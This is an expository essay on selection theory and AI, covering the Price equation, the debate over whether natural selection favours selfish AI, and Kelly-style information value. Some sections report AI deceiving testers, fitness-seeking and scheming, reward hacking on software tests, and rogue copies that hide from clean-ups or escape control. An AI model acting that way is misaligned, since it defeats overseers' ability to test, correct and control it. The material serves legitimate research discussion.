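# When does selection for persistence reward AI systems that create useful information?

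## Selection, persistence and useful information

Some AI assistants, models and features stay in use for years, attract money and become the starting point for new versions, while others disappear within months. Over time, the AI in use consists more and more of whatever lasted and spread, regardless of why it did. Biologists call this kind of process selection and have worked out a good deal of mathematics for it. That mathematics is relevant to the question of when selection favours AI systems that give people useful information and when it favours something else.

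Suppose two AI assistants are sold to accounting firms. Assistant A answers tax questions correctly more often, but Assistant B stores a firm's templates and client notes in a format that no competing product can read. Every year, each product gains new customers equal to a fifth of its existing base. A also loses a tenth of its customers each year when budgets tighten, while B loses none because leaving would mean weeks of retyping. B's market share therefore grows, even though no firm wanted worse tax advice.

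### Fitness and lineage

Selection is a change in how common different types are that happens because some types last longer or leave more copies than others. Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, says any claim about selection must specify four things: the units, the arena (the whole set of units), the character whose average may change, and the target (the quantity whose association with the character drives that change). For the accounting firms, the units are installed assistants, the arena is the market, the character is accuracy, and the target is growth in customers. Researchers disagree over whether such processes in AI are Darwinian natural selection, but this general definition applies either way.

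The target goes by the name of fitness: the factor by which a type's numbers or share multiply in one period. Survival counts towards it as much as copying does. *Foundations of Ecological and Evolutionary Change*, a 2025 paper, writes the fitness of an individual as

w = β − δ + 1

where β stands for births and δ for deaths. With customers in place of organisms, assistant A has a fitness of 0.2 − 0.1 + 1 = 1.1 and assistant B a fitness of 1.2. A product that neither gains nor loses anyone has a fitness of exactly 1, which is enough to hold its place in a stagnant market and too little in a growing one.

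A lineage is a group of AI systems that share inherited features, such as a model family or a training recipe. Developers make many new models by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data, so a model's parent is often recorded. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) represents these relationships as a tree. The root is a pretrained model without any fine-tuning, and every other model has exactly one parent.

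Family trees of real AI models can be large. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the biggest public repository. IBM's Granite 3.1 had 146 recorded descendants over five generations, but only two of its eighteen direct offspring had offspring of their own. Judged by their metadata, models from one family resemble each other more than random pairs do, but two models fine-tuned from the same parent resemble each other more than either resembles the parent. Faithful copying with occasional random errors would not produce that pattern. Developers change what they inherit quickly and tend to change it in the same direction, for instance from multilingual support towards English only.

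### Persistence without copying

Persistence means continuing to exist or be used over time. Reproduction means producing new units that carry over features of the old ones. Software can easily do either without the other. A fraud detector that a bank installs once and never replaces persists without reproducing. A chatbot character reproduces when developers copy it into fifty apps, even if all of those apps are short-lived.

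The broadest recent account of persistence comes from Wong, Cleland and colleagues (2023), in *On the roles of function and selection in evolving systems*. It covers minerals and stars as well as organisms, and it names three sources of selection:

- **Static persistence.** A configuration lasts because no easy route leads from it to a more stable one. Minerals that formed deep in the Earth's mantle survive at the surface for this reason.
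- **Dynamic persistence.** A process keeps itself going by drawing on a supply of energy, even as its material changes. Stars, hurricanes and living things all do this. Any process that helps the system continue counts as a function, and selection favours it.
- **Novelty generation.** Some systems keep inventing new functions, and where many useful configurations remain untried, selection favours the capacity to find them.

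Wong and colleagues also apply their formalism to symbolic systems, including computer code. AI products offer loose parallels. An old model buried in a company's software may survive because removing it is inconvenient, whereas a commercial chatbot needs constant revenue, electricity and engineering to survive.

Two papers disagree about how much selection for function explains. *The Role of Selection for Function in Aging and Chronic Diseases* (2025) treats it as an evolutionary mechanism in its own right, with Darwinian selection as a special case. In *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*, Thomas, Hamant and colleagues (2026) use the phrase only to describe a pattern, that some configurations last longer than others, and not a cause that competes with Darwinian selection. Seed dormancy is one of their examples. Standard theory already explains why some seeds stay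 dormant through several good springs, based on the long-run growth of the plant's lineage. The idea of persistence only highlights how variation in waiting times protects the population.

The narrower reading is safer for AI because we can know that a product persisted without knowing why. Thomas and colleagues also attach two conditions. Differential persistence requires several variants to exist at the same time, so the survival of a product with no rivals is not evidence that it outcompeted anything. Persistence also cannot produce cumulative improvement unless something keeps supplying new variants. If customers drop the worst of ten assistants every year and nobody launches a new one, quality may rise for a while, but it can never exceed that of the best of the original ten. In *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, Hodgson and Knudsen (2006) draw a related distinction in economic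 life between subset selection and generative selection.

### What gets selected, and who selects

In AI, the unit of selection can be a whole model family or a training recipe, meaning the combination of data, rewards and procedures a developer uses to make models. It can also be smaller, such as a product feature that remembers past conversations, or a persona. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes how a language model learns to simulate many characters during its first phase of training, and how further training then draws out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On that account, a lot of selection takes place inside a single model before any customer has seen it.

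Several selectors then act on these units, and they do not look at the same evidence.

| Selector | Chooses among | Typical grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Training process | Sampled answers, and through them habits and personas | Reward score |
| Developer | Trained versions, recipes, features | Test results, cost, expected revenue |
| Buyer | Products and model families | Price, contract terms, fit with existing software |
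| User | Assistants, and whether to come back | Perceived help, habit, effort of switching |

Different selectors can favour different behaviour. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a 2025 essay by Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris, starts from the principle that a pattern of computation inside an AI gains influence to the extent that the behaviour it produces causes the pattern to be selected. If training were the only selector, no pattern would do better than one that pursued only reward. But developers also test models before release and retrain those they dislike, so a model that pursues reward too openly is less likely to be selected at that stage. The essay adds that a pattern can often gain influence by aiming at something merely correlated with selection. For example, a model that tries to make developers speak well of it will usually end up with more influence,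 because models that developers praise also tend to be deployed.

### The Price equation

George Price, a chemist and science journalist who turned to evolutionary theory in London, published a formula in 1970 that ties these ideas together. In words, the change in the average level of a trait equals the covariance between the trait and fitness, plus the average change between parents and offspring, with each parent weighted by its fitness. In symbols:

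Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is a unit's level of the trait, and z̄ is the average over all units. w now stands for relative fitness, which is a unit's own growth factor divided by the average growth factor, so its mean is 1. Cov is the covariance, which is positive when units with more of the trait tend to be fitter. E denotes an average, and Δz is the difference in the trait between a parent and its offspring. The equation follows from the new average, which is E(w(z + Δz)) because each parent contributes offspring in proportion to w. Subtracting the old average leaves E(wz) − E(z) + E(w Δz), and because w averages 1, the first two terms equal the covariance.

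The covariance is the selection term. The other term, called transmission, collects everything that changes between parent and offspring for other reasons.

In the example of the two assistants, z is 1 for the informative type, A, and 0 for the other type, B, so the average of z is A's share of customers. Each type starts with 1,000 customers, so A's share is 50%. After a year A has 1,100 customers and B has 1,200, so A's share is 1,100 out of 2,300, or 47.8%. The equation gives the same drop of 2.2 percentage points. Average fitness is 1.15, so A's relative fitness is 1.1/1.15 = 0.957. The covariance is 0.5 × 0.957 − 0.5 = −0.022, and with perfect copying the transmission term is zero.

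Both types gained customers. The accurate assistant, A, grew by 10% a year, and after ten such years it would have about 2,590 customers but less than 30% of the market. An observer who followed only A might therefore wrongly conclude that the market rewards accuracy. Average fitness still rises every year, so a population can become steadily better at growing while it becomes less informative. R. A. Fisher's fundamental theorem guarantees this rise in fitness when offspring are exact copies. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) derives the theorem for AI systems that design their successors and shows that the guarantee holds only while mutation is very rare.

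Transmission can add to the loss. Suppose one in twenty of A's installations loses its accuracy during the year, perhaps because a developer swaps in a cheaper version. The transmission term is then −0.024, and the informative share drops to 45.4%. Developers alter the models on Hugging Face quickly and uniformly, so we shouldn't assume that this term is small in AI.

Price's equation is an identity and predicts nothing by itself. Critics have compared it to saying that a football team wins by scoring more goals than its opponent. Gardner accepts the comparison but replies that a child new to the game needs exactly that information. The equation defines selection generally enough to cover any units, including ones that only persist. *Why Does Life Exist?* (2026) gives a model of such units, in which systems face unknown future demands and survive only if they can still meet them. If nothing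 is known about what those demands will be, each additional possible demand that a system can still meet doubles its chance of survival. A single round of this filtering is a special case of Price's equation, with a covariance term but no transmission term. It rewards flexibility, whether or not the system informs anyone.

Training also fits the definition. *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning* (Frank, 2025) derives natural selection and the gradient methods that train neural networks from the same equation. A single model in training corresponds to the limiting case of a population whose members are nearly identical.

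Because the selection term is a covariance, a trait can spread without contributing to fitness if it occurs together with something that does. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev bred foxes only for tameness, and within a few generations some also had floppy ears. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) found another case in a small language model. They trained it on multiple-choice arithmetic, rewarded it only for correct answers, and attached to each question a hint suggesting one of the four options. Across training runs, they varied how often the hint was right, from 10% to 90% of the time.

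Models trained with hints that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a later test. Models trained with hints that were right 10% or 25% of the time, or with no hints, were hardly swayed. Price's covariance, summed over the training steps, matched the measured change in hint-following to within 0.033, on a scale where 1 means that the answer always moves with the hint. The reward depended only on whether the answer was true, but it still produced a habit of agreeing with hints, because agreement and truth were correlated during training.

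### Useful to whom?

Useful information lets its receiver act better by the receiver's own aims. A correct statement about a tax deduction is useful to a client before the filing deadline and may be useless the day after. A record of which phrases keep that client in the chat can be very useful to the vendor and of no use to the client. Mutual information, the standard measure of how much seeing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, can't determine usefulness because it doesn't take anyone's aims into account. Wong and colleagues' own measure, functional information, is relative in a similar way, because it has a value only for a stated function. An enzyme scores above zero for the reaction it speeds up and at or near zero for most others.

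In their account, however, information matters because it helps the system that processes it to persist. A bacterium that senses sugar eats the sugar itself. An AI assistant gives information to the user, while any growth goes to the assistant and its lineage. Something has to connect the information to that growth, such as a renewed subscription or a developer's decision to build the next version on the same model, and the connection may be weak or missing.

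Let z be the average gain that a system's users get from its information, judged by their own aims, and let w be the system's relative fitness. The question is then when Cov(w, z) is greater than zero, meaning that systems whose information helps users more also tend to have higher fitness. The sign can differ between selectors. Training that rewards verified answers can produce a positive covariance in the same year that contract renewals produce a negative one, and which systems people end up using depends on both.

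## Whether natural selection acts on AI systems

Under Price's equation, any covariance between a trait and relative fitness counts as selection, so AI products undergo selection in that sense whenever those with a particular trait tend to grow faster. Biologists usually mean more than this by natural selection, namely the process that produced eyes and venom over many generations and left most animals with a drive to stay alive. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) that this process will probably shape AI too, and that the most successful systems will then be selfish, deceptive and hard to switch off.

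### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks starts from evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: individuals must differ from one another, later individuals must resemble earlier ones, and some variants must spread faster than others. He adds that competition between companies and between armies will weaken developers' safety measures, and that natural selection tends to favour selfishness. He calls a system selfish if it spreads its own information at the expense of others, with or without intent. Lions that kill the cubs of rival males are selfish in this sense.

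He compares two AI agents working for businesses. One is told never to break the law, and the other is told not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can and more, so it will generally earn more for its owner, and other firms will copy it.

AI systems today meet the condition of variation, as the model families on Hugging Face show, and Hendrycks expects more variety as armies, companies and private users adapt general models to their own needs. But selection can only change traits that differ among the available systems. If every assistant flattered its users equally, competition between assistants could not make flattery more common, although developers might still train all of them to flatter more.

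Later AI systems also resemble earlier ones, because even developers who train a model from scratch usually reuse data, architectures and training environments. Hendrycks adds that this kind of retention doesn't require reproduction. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* supports him with a simulation in which units alter their own surroundings and Darwinian evolution continues without reproduction.

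Selection can shape later AI systems only if they keep the trait that made earlier ones succeed. If developers keep rewriting whatever made the last version popular, its popularity has little effect on the next one. In the example of the accounting firms, such changes had a larger effect than a year of market selection. Hendrycks, by contrast, treats rapid change between versions as a sign that evolution is fast.

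Some AI systems spread faster than others, but it is much less clear which traits are responsible. Hendrycks speculates that systems may spread by being useful, only appearing useful, being hard to deactivate, or gaining power over resources and people. His example of web browsers shows that these traits can favor different competitors. Internet Explorer had an advantage for years because some websites required it and Microsoft kept users from removing it, but it lost to Chrome after gaining a reputation for being slow and insecure.

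Hendrycks cites the move from Deep Blue, IBM's chess program, to deep learning as evidence that competition erodes safety. Engineers could inspect Deep Blue's rules, but they mostly can't inspect how deep learning systems work. Developers did trade transparency for performance, but in other industries competition has gone together with greater safety. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, gives the example of airlines, which compete hard and have become much safer because passengers care about safety, accidents damage reputations and regulators set standards. The Lockerbie bombing of 1988 exposed security failures at Pan Am, and the legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

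One likely reason for the difference is how easily customers notice a failure. Plane crashes make the news, but a client who overpays tax on an AI assistant's advice may never find out. Competition should therefore improve AI systems mainly in ways that buyers and regulators can observe.

### Degrees of Darwinian evolution

Boudry and Friederich mainly object to the step from natural selection to selfishness. They accept that AI may meet Lewontin's conditions, but those conditions are minimal. In their view, Hendrycks uses this broad definition to show that selection will occur, then draws conclusions that hold only for blind selection, in which nobody with foresight chooses what survives.

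They make the difference precise with a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space" with several dimensions. These include how faithfully individuals copy their features, whether small changes in design usually lead to small changes in success, and how far success depends on an individual's own characteristics rather than on accident. Some populations are clear cases of Darwinian evolution and others are marginal. For instance, most computer viruses copy themselves but don't mutate, and empires grow at different rates without clearly reproducing.

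AI development differs from clear cases of natural selection. Developers borrow ideas from rival systems, so lineages merge as well as branch. They sometimes redesign a system from scratch instead of modifying it slightly, and they can partly predict what a change will do. Boudry and Friederich give most weight to the fact that intelligent people decide which systems to keep. They argue that those people's criteria would determine which traits spread even if all variation were random.

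Borrowing ideas is the weakest of these points, because it can speed up adaptation even though it makes a lineage harder to trace. Bacteria take genes from quite different lineages, which helps them evolve resistance to antibiotics without waiting for the right mutation. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026) describes how a language model might similarly find and incorporate code that it needs to replicate.

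Boudry and Friederich compare AI to domesticated animals, which they define as animals whose reproduction humans control. Dogs meet all of Lewontin's conditions. Breeders killed aggressive dogs or kept them from mating, and this severe selection made many breeds meek and obedient, the opposite of selfish. But people also bred some dogs to fight, so domesticated animals aren't necessarily safe. Similarly, an army that fully controlled the reproduction of its AI weapons could breed them to be as lethal as possible.

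A clever system might subvert this process by working out which traits its breeders want and pretending to have them. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system with a reason to pretend must already be selfish, so the pretence can't explain where the selfishness came from. For the explanation to be Darwinian, each generation would have to be slightly more selfish than the last, without developers ever selecting effectively against the trend. This is a good reply to an evolutionary account of how selfishness begins, but it doesn't rule out selfish aims that arise in other ways, such as during the training of a single model. Boudry and Friederich also acknowledge that other disasters involving deception remain possible.

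Control of reproduction is also a disputed test of domestication. Lord, Larson and colleagues argue in *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (2025) that domestic species came from more varied relationships than human control, and that no earlier definition reliably separates them from other species. Boudry and Friederich themselves note that most house cats choose their own mates. Control over AI varies too. A company can delete a model that runs only on its own servers but can't recall one that thousands of people have downloaded.

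Boudry and Friederich concede that Hendrycks's conclusion holds under certain conditions. If AI systems copied themselves without human supervision, varied, and competed for computing power and money over many generations, they would probably come to seek dominance and resist being switched off. They call this "going feral", after domestic animals that escape and breed on their own. They add that escaping human control would not by itself make selection blind, because a sufficiently intelligent AI could plan its own successors.

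### Breeders and ecosystems

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, a team of two evolutionary biologists and an AI researcher, took up the argument in PNAS in April 2026. Their paper, *Evolvable AI: Threats of a new major transition in evolution*, distinguishes two scenarios. In a breeder scenario, humans set the criteria for success and control reproduction. In an ecosystem scenario, selection arises from an open environment and nobody sets the criteria.

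Tierra, an early experiment in digital evolution, is an ecosystem inside a sealed computer. Small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time, and parasites have evolved among them, as have parasites of those parasites. The Darwin Gödel Machine is harder to classify. It repeatedly picks a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a modified version, and tests it on programming problems. Müller and colleagues think such techniques are moving closer to an ecosystem. Boudry disagrees in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?* (2026), because humans chose the programming problems, and success on them largely determines which agents are picked for modification.

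Müller and colleagues doubt that domestication is a reassuring precedent. Breeders selected cattle for milk and maize for larger cobs, and neither trait affected the breeders' ability to control reproduction. Developers select AI for cognitive ability, which is the advantage that lets humans control other species. Boudry answers that chess programs now play far better than any grandmaster and have not become harder to control. His example shows that a system can be highly skilled without a desire to dominate, but it is weaker evidence about agents with access to code, email and money, because a chess program has no means of escaping control.

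The two sides also disagree about what having many selectors implies. Müller and colleagues argue that a firm may select for docility while downstream platforms select for engagement or the ability to evade filters. Boudry replies that selection by thousands of independent breeders is still breeding. Medieval farmers had no central breeding programme, and their many separate choices produced crops with very different traits. He thinks this diversity makes it less likely that all AI will converge on one selfish type.

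Müller and colleagues' warning about imperfect control applies once AI systems can reproduce on their own. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* (HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, 2026) explains that imperfect control selects most strongly for traits that help systems escape it.

Suppose a rogue program has a million ordinary copies and a hundred copies of a variant that hides better. A clean-up deletes 99.9% of the ordinary copies and 10% of the variant. That leaves 1,000 ordinary copies and 90 of the variant, whose share has risen from 0.01% to about 8%. A second clean-up leaves about one ordinary copy and 81 of the variant. The clean-ups have cut the total from a million to 82, but if the survivors multiply again, nearly all their descendants will be good at hiding. Boudry accepts this logic and expects an arms race like the one between computer viruses and antivirus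 software, which has gone on for decades without a catastrophe.

In July 2026, PNAS published a shorter version of Boudry's case as a letter, *Domesticated, not feral*. He agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous but thinks Müller and colleagues overstated how close it is. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and others in which they broke into computers to do so. They acknowledge that this ability did not evolve but argue that it makes a move to the ecosystem scenario possible.

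That scenario requires more than copying. The copies would also have to obtain computing power, avoid deletion and pass on differences that affect their success. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) calls for assessing how evolvable deployed systems are, because without measurable thresholds regulators can't tell when a system's evolution has gone beyond breeding.

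### A developer as breeder

A developer can select among models, as a breeder selects among animals, before any customer is involved. Suppose a company runs alignment tests on a new model to check whether it behaves as intended. The model deceives the testers more often than the previous version did, so the company shelves it.

The market plays no part in this selection because customers never get to buy the model. They might have disliked it, or bought it in large numbers without noticing the deception. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to try to eliminate deceitful systems, and Boudry writes that AI labs already respond to deception by retraining the model and selecting against the behaviour in later releases. To the extent that labs do this, developers can still choose which behaviours to select for, despite competition.

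Shelving a model stops only that version while the lineage continues, and it can be expensive. If customers move to whichever company has the newest model, a careful developer loses some growth each time it rejects one. Whether competition has the effect Hendrycks worries about then depends on how much growth developers are willing to give up, and for how long.

### When breeders select on what sells

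Darwin wrote that man "selects only for his own good". Companies select AI systems much as breeders select animals, and a company's own good includes revenue. The people who need useful information are usually not the ones doing the selecting.

Boudry accepts that human breeding of AI systems can do harm. He compares systems that people breed for engagement to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be as addictive as possible, and he blames the pursuit of profit rather than blind evolution. That is a reasonable way to assign responsibility, but it doesn't affect whether the harmful trait spreads. Boudry also describes today's domesticated AI as so obedient and helpful that it can be annoyingly cautious and sycophantic. If sycophancy makes answers less accurate, human breeding has made the information less useful without any system going feral.

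A company can also foresee revenue without foreseeing which traits its choices will favour. Darwin called it unconscious selection when people changed a breed by favouring certain animals, with no plan to change it. Something similar happens when a company offers two versions of an assistant to random groups of users and keeps the one that more people return to. The company knows it is selecting for return visits, but it may not know whether people came back for better answers, warmer praise or a habit-forming notification. *Getting Back to Nature*, a review of how domestic animals and plants become feral, likewise distinguishes deliberate artificial selection from the unintended effects of human propagation.

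Safety tests before release can oppose this pressure if they are strong enough. Suppose a developer has two kinds of candidate model. Candid models pass the tests 90% of the time and attract one million customers if released. Ingratiating models pass only 60% of the time but attract 1.6 million. On average, a candid candidate brings in 900,000 customers and an ingratiating one brings in 960,000, even though the tests reject ingratiating models four times as often. The developer could reverse this result by passing fewer than 56.25% of ingratiating models or by finding a way for candid models to attract more customers.

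### Being selected and wanting to be selected

A trait can spread because it leads to selection, even if nothing wants to be selected. A moth's wing pattern can deceive birds without the moth knowing what the pattern does. In *What Does AI Want?* (2026), Boudry uses this example to argue that language models only appear to deceive. He says the moth's genes became common because the pattern worked, whereas a deployed model's future propagation does not depend on whether it deceives anyone.

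That may be true of a model in a single conversation, but it is doubtful for a lineage. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, including false ones that the scorer believed. Customers renew subscriptions partly because of what they think an assistant did for them, and that income helps pay for its successors. Misleading answers can therefore help a lineage grow even if no model has that aim.

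Some models might want to be selected, though, or want something very close to it, such as a high reward in training. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, calls these models fitness-seekers. Its *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) contrasts them with schemers, which want to be selected only as a means to some further goal, and with systems whose mixture of other motives happens to produce behaviour that training favours. All three kinds can behave almost identically during training, so a model's success there doesn't reveal its motive.

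An AI system's motive affects how it behaves when circumstances change. An assistant that flatters out of habit will probably keep flattering when nobody is scoring it, while one that flatters only for reward might stop, or might tamper with the scoring system if it could. Redwood Research suggests testing for such motives by making a model a genuine offer of control over its own training on an isolated computer. If it believes the offer, a model that cares only about its current reward should set that reward to the maximum, which would reveal its motive. A model that wants to remain in use should behave well, because it expects developers to reject it otherwise.

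When a developer rejects a deceptive model for failing such tests, the next model may be honest or may deceive in ways that are harder to detect. Repeated training against the same tests makes the second outcome more likely.

These types are idealised, and evidence that real models resemble them is still limited. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) reports that current systems routinely write the expected answers to software tests directly into their code, or play down problems, to score well. It describes this behaviour as somewhat incoherent but increasingly like fitness-seeking. If this description is right, it weakens Boudry's claim that a desire for self-preservation must come either from direct programming or from thousands of generations of blind selection, because ordinary training of one model would be a third route.

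### What different claims require

Many claims about which AI systems will persist require only differential growth, meaning that a trait makes some systems gain share faster than others. Other claims also require that new variants keep appearing and that successful features carry over through many rounds. The most alarming claims require unsupervised copying as well.

| Claim | What it requires |
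|---|---|
| Products that are hard to leave gain market share | Differential growth |
| Traders with accurate beliefs come to hold most of the wealth | Differential growth |
| Assistants that help their users more gain more customers | Differential growth, and a link from the user's gain to the assistant's income |
| Training makes flattering answers more common | Repeated selection among a model's answers |
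| Imitations of useful answers become more convincing with each version | Inheritance and fresh variation over many rounds |
| Blind evolution gives AI systems a drive to survive and multiply | Inheritance, fresh variation and unsupervised copying over many generations |

Boudry and Friederich's objections apply mainly to the last of these claims. Domestication can prevent blind evolution, but it doesn't guarantee that developers will keep the systems that inform their users best.

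## How information raises a population's growth rate

Biologists can sometimes calculate exactly how much faster a wild plant's lineage grows when its seeds respond to information about the weather. Wild plants have no breeder, whereas human breeders can favour or neglect informative AI systems.

Desert annuals are plants that live for a single season. If all the seeds of a lineage sprout after the first rain, one drought can kill them all. Many seeds therefore stay dormant for a year or more, although this means missing some good years. This is an example of bet-hedging, which means spreading a lineage over several behaviours so that no single event destroys it. Seeds can do better if something they can sense, such as the amount of autumn rain, helps to predict the season. A 1956 result about gambling, which evolutionary biologists later applied to organisms, can be used to calculate how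 much better.

### Why long-run growth follows the average logarithm

Lacoste, Rivoire and Tourigny (2023), in *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty*, give the example of a population that doubles in good years and falls to a third of its size in bad ones, with both equally likely. The population tends to shrink over time, even though the average of 2 and 1/3 is 7/6, because one good year and one bad year together multiply it by 2 × 1/3 = 2/3. After ten good years and ten bad ones, 1,000 plants would become about 17.

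The ordinary average overstates typical growth here because growth multiplies from year to year. A population's size after many years is its starting size times the fitness in each year, and taking logarithms turns that product into a sum. Over a long period, the sum divided by the number of years approaches the average logarithm of fitness. In the example, the average logarithm to base 2 is −0.29, so the population typically shrinks by about 18% a year. The average over all possible histories is still 7/6, but a few extremely lucky histories account for most of it.

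This reasoning applies when everyone faces the same conditions at the same time, as in a drought. Bergstrom and Lachmann call this aggregate risk in *Shannon Information and Biological Fitness* (2004) and contrast it with predation, which mostly strikes individuals separately. In a large population, individual luck averages out within each year, so the ordinary average would be the right one to use.

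The rule can also fail in small populations. *Geometric-Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long-Term Survival Probability* discusses an earlier finding that, in populations of about a hundred, the type with slightly faster long-run growth can be less likely to take over.

### Entropy, mutual information and divergence

Three quantities from information theory are enough to state the main result. The first is entropy, which measures how uncertain the weather is:

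H(E) = −Σ p(e) log p(e)

E is the state of the environment, p(e) is the probability of state e, and the sum runs over all states. Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. If wet and dry years are equally likely, the entropy is 1 bit. It falls to 0.47 bits if nine years in ten are wet, and to zero if every year is wet.

When entropy is higher, more histories are likely to occur. Five wet years and five dry years can occur in 252 orders, but nine wet years and one dry year can occur in only 10. Over a large number of years N, there are about 2^(N × H) likely histories, where H is the entropy per year in bits.

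Mutual information is the amount by which a cue C reduces this uncertainty:

I(E; C) = H(E) − H(E|C)

H(E|C) is the average entropy that remains once the cue is known. Suppose wet and dry years are equally likely, and autumn rain correctly predicts 90% of each. Knowing the autumn rain reduces the uncertainty about the coming year from 1 bit to 0.47 bits, so the cue provides 0.53 bits of information. A perfect cue would provide 1 bit, and a cue unrelated to the kind of year would provide none.

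The third quantity, Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one set of proportions is from another:

D(p‖x) = Σ p(e) log [p(e)/x(e)]

Here p(e) is again the probability of each kind of year, and x(e) is the share of a lineage's seeds that suit that kind of year. The divergence is zero when x(e) equals p(e) for every kind of year. If the years split 50/50 and the seeds 80/20, it is 0.32 bits. If no seeds suit a kind of year that sometimes occurs, the divergence is infinite.

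None of these formulas mentions survival or offspring, so it is surprising that mutual information can measure a gain in fitness.

### Kelly's gambler

Kelly's *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (1956) first connected information to growth rate. In its example, a gambler bets on baseball games between two equally good teams and has a private wire that reports each result while bets at even money are still open. If the wire is always right, the gambler can stake everything on each game and double the money every time, which is a growth rate of 1 bit per game.

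Now suppose the wire is right 90% of the time. Staking everything in each game still gives the highest expected capital, which grows by a factor of 1.8 per game. But the first wrong report ruins the gambler, and the chance of 20 games without one is only 12%.

Kelly's gambler instead stakes a fixed fraction f of the current capital. Each win multiplies the capital by 1 + f and each loss by 1 − f, so with a probability q of a correct report, the long-run growth rate is:

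G = q log(1 + f) + (1 − q) log(1 − f)

The best fraction to bet is 2q − 1, which is 80% for this wire. A correct report then multiplies the capital by 1.8 and a wrong one by 0.2. The capital grows at a rate of 0.53 bits per game, a factor of about 1.44. This rate equals the mutual information between the report and the result.

Kelly showed that a gambler who follows this rule will eventually get ahead of anyone who always stakes a different fraction, and stay ahead, but this can take a long time. If the wire is right 55% of the time, the best stake is 10% of capital and the growth rate is only 0.007 bits per game. A rule of thumb in Lacoste and colleagues implies that luck affects the gambler's capital more than growth does for roughly the first 400 games.

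According to *KellyBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI agents on betting, the mathematician Ed Thorp applied the method's logic to blackjack and later to securities.

### When a mismatch is fatal

Bergstrom and Lachmann applied the gambling model to a lineage, which spreads offspring over possible environments as a gambler spreads money over possible results. In the example below, a desert plant's seeds come in two forms, one for wet years and one for dry years, and a plant with the wrong form dies without offspring. The fitness values come from Donaldson-Matasci, Bergstrom and Lachmann's *The fitness value of information* (2010).

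| | Wet year | Dry year |
|---|---|---|
| Wet-year form | 7 | 0 |
| Dry-year form | 0 | 3.5 |

If a share x of the seeds has the wet-year form, the lineage multiplies by 7x in a wet year and by 3.5(1 − x) in a dry one. More generally, let d(e) be the fitness of the right form in environment e and x(e) the share of seeds with that form. The long-run growth rate is the average logarithm:

g = Σ p(e) log [d(e) x(e)] = Σ p(e) log d(e) + Σ p(e) log x(e)

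Only the second sum depends on how the lineage divides its seeds. Adding and subtracting Σ p(e) log p(e) splits that sum into two familiar quantities:

g = Σ p(e) log d(e) − H(E) − D(p‖x)

The first term is the best possible growth rate, which the lineage would reach if every seed always had the right form for the weather. Uncertainty about the weather lowers this rate by exactly the weather's entropy. The last term is the further reduction from dividing the seeds in proportions that differ from the weather's true probabilities.

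The lineage therefore grows fastest when x(e) = p(e), which makes the divergence zero. This strategy is called proportional betting. With equally likely wet and dry years, half the seeds should have each form, even though the wet-year form produces twice as many offspring when it succeeds. Kelly's gambler likewise ignores the posted odds and divides the money in proportion to the probabilities.

When wet and dry years are equally likely, the best possible growth rate for this plant is 2.31 bits per year. Subtracting 1 bit of entropy leaves 1.31 bits for a lineage that splits its seeds evenly between the two types, so it multiplies by about 2.47 a year. A lineage with 80% wet-year seeds loses a further 0.32 bits and multiplies by 1.98 a year. Starting from equal numbers, the evenly split lineage would outnumber it by 87 to 1 after ten wet and ten dry years. A lineage with only wet-year seeds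 would have the highest expected offspring in any single year, 3.5 per seed, but would die out in the first dry year.

*Redefining Fitness* (Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp, 2025) derives the same three terms and shows that selection among types has the form of Bayesian learning, the standard way to revise probabilities in light of evidence. A type gains share in the population if its fitness was above average, just as a hypothesis gains probability under Bayes' rule if it predicted the evidence better than the average hypothesis did. In this model, a type's mix of seeds amounts to a forecast of the weather, and the types with the best forecasts take over without any plant calculating anything.

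The divergence term has a counterpart in finance. *Objective and subjective entropy measures of portfolio suboptimality* (2026) shows that a portfolio's growth rate falls short of the maximum by the divergence between the true probabilities and those under which the portfolio would be the best choice. An investor who believed those mistaken probabilities would expect the portfolio to grow faster than the one that actually grows fastest.

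A better mix of seeds can remove the divergence but can't make up for worse years. *Weather the storm by spreading your investments* (Ortiz-Ross, 2025) describes models, based on 30 years of data, of ten Sonoran Desert species under predicted changes in rainfall. In the models, a fall in average rainfall did more harm than less reliable rainfall, and switching to an ideal germination strategy helped only slightly. Less rain lowers the first term of the formula, which the proportions of seeds don't affect.

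### What a cue adds

Suppose the plant can now produce a different mix of seeds after each cue. The same derivation gives:

g = Σ p(e) log d(e) − H(E|C) − D(p(e|c)‖x(e|c))

With a cue, the entropy term is the uncertainty that remains once the cue is known, and the divergence term compares how the lineage divides its seeds with the odds given that cue, averaged over cues. If the lineage bets proportionally with and without the cue, both divergences are zero. The best possible rate is the same in both cases, so the gain is H(E) − H(E|C), the mutual information, and doesn't depend on the payoffs of 7 and 3.5.

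The fitness value of information is biologists' term for the increase in long-run growth rate that a cue makes possible. When two states are equally likely, a perfect cue has a fitness value of 1 bit and doubles growth per generation, in this case from 2.47 to 4.95.

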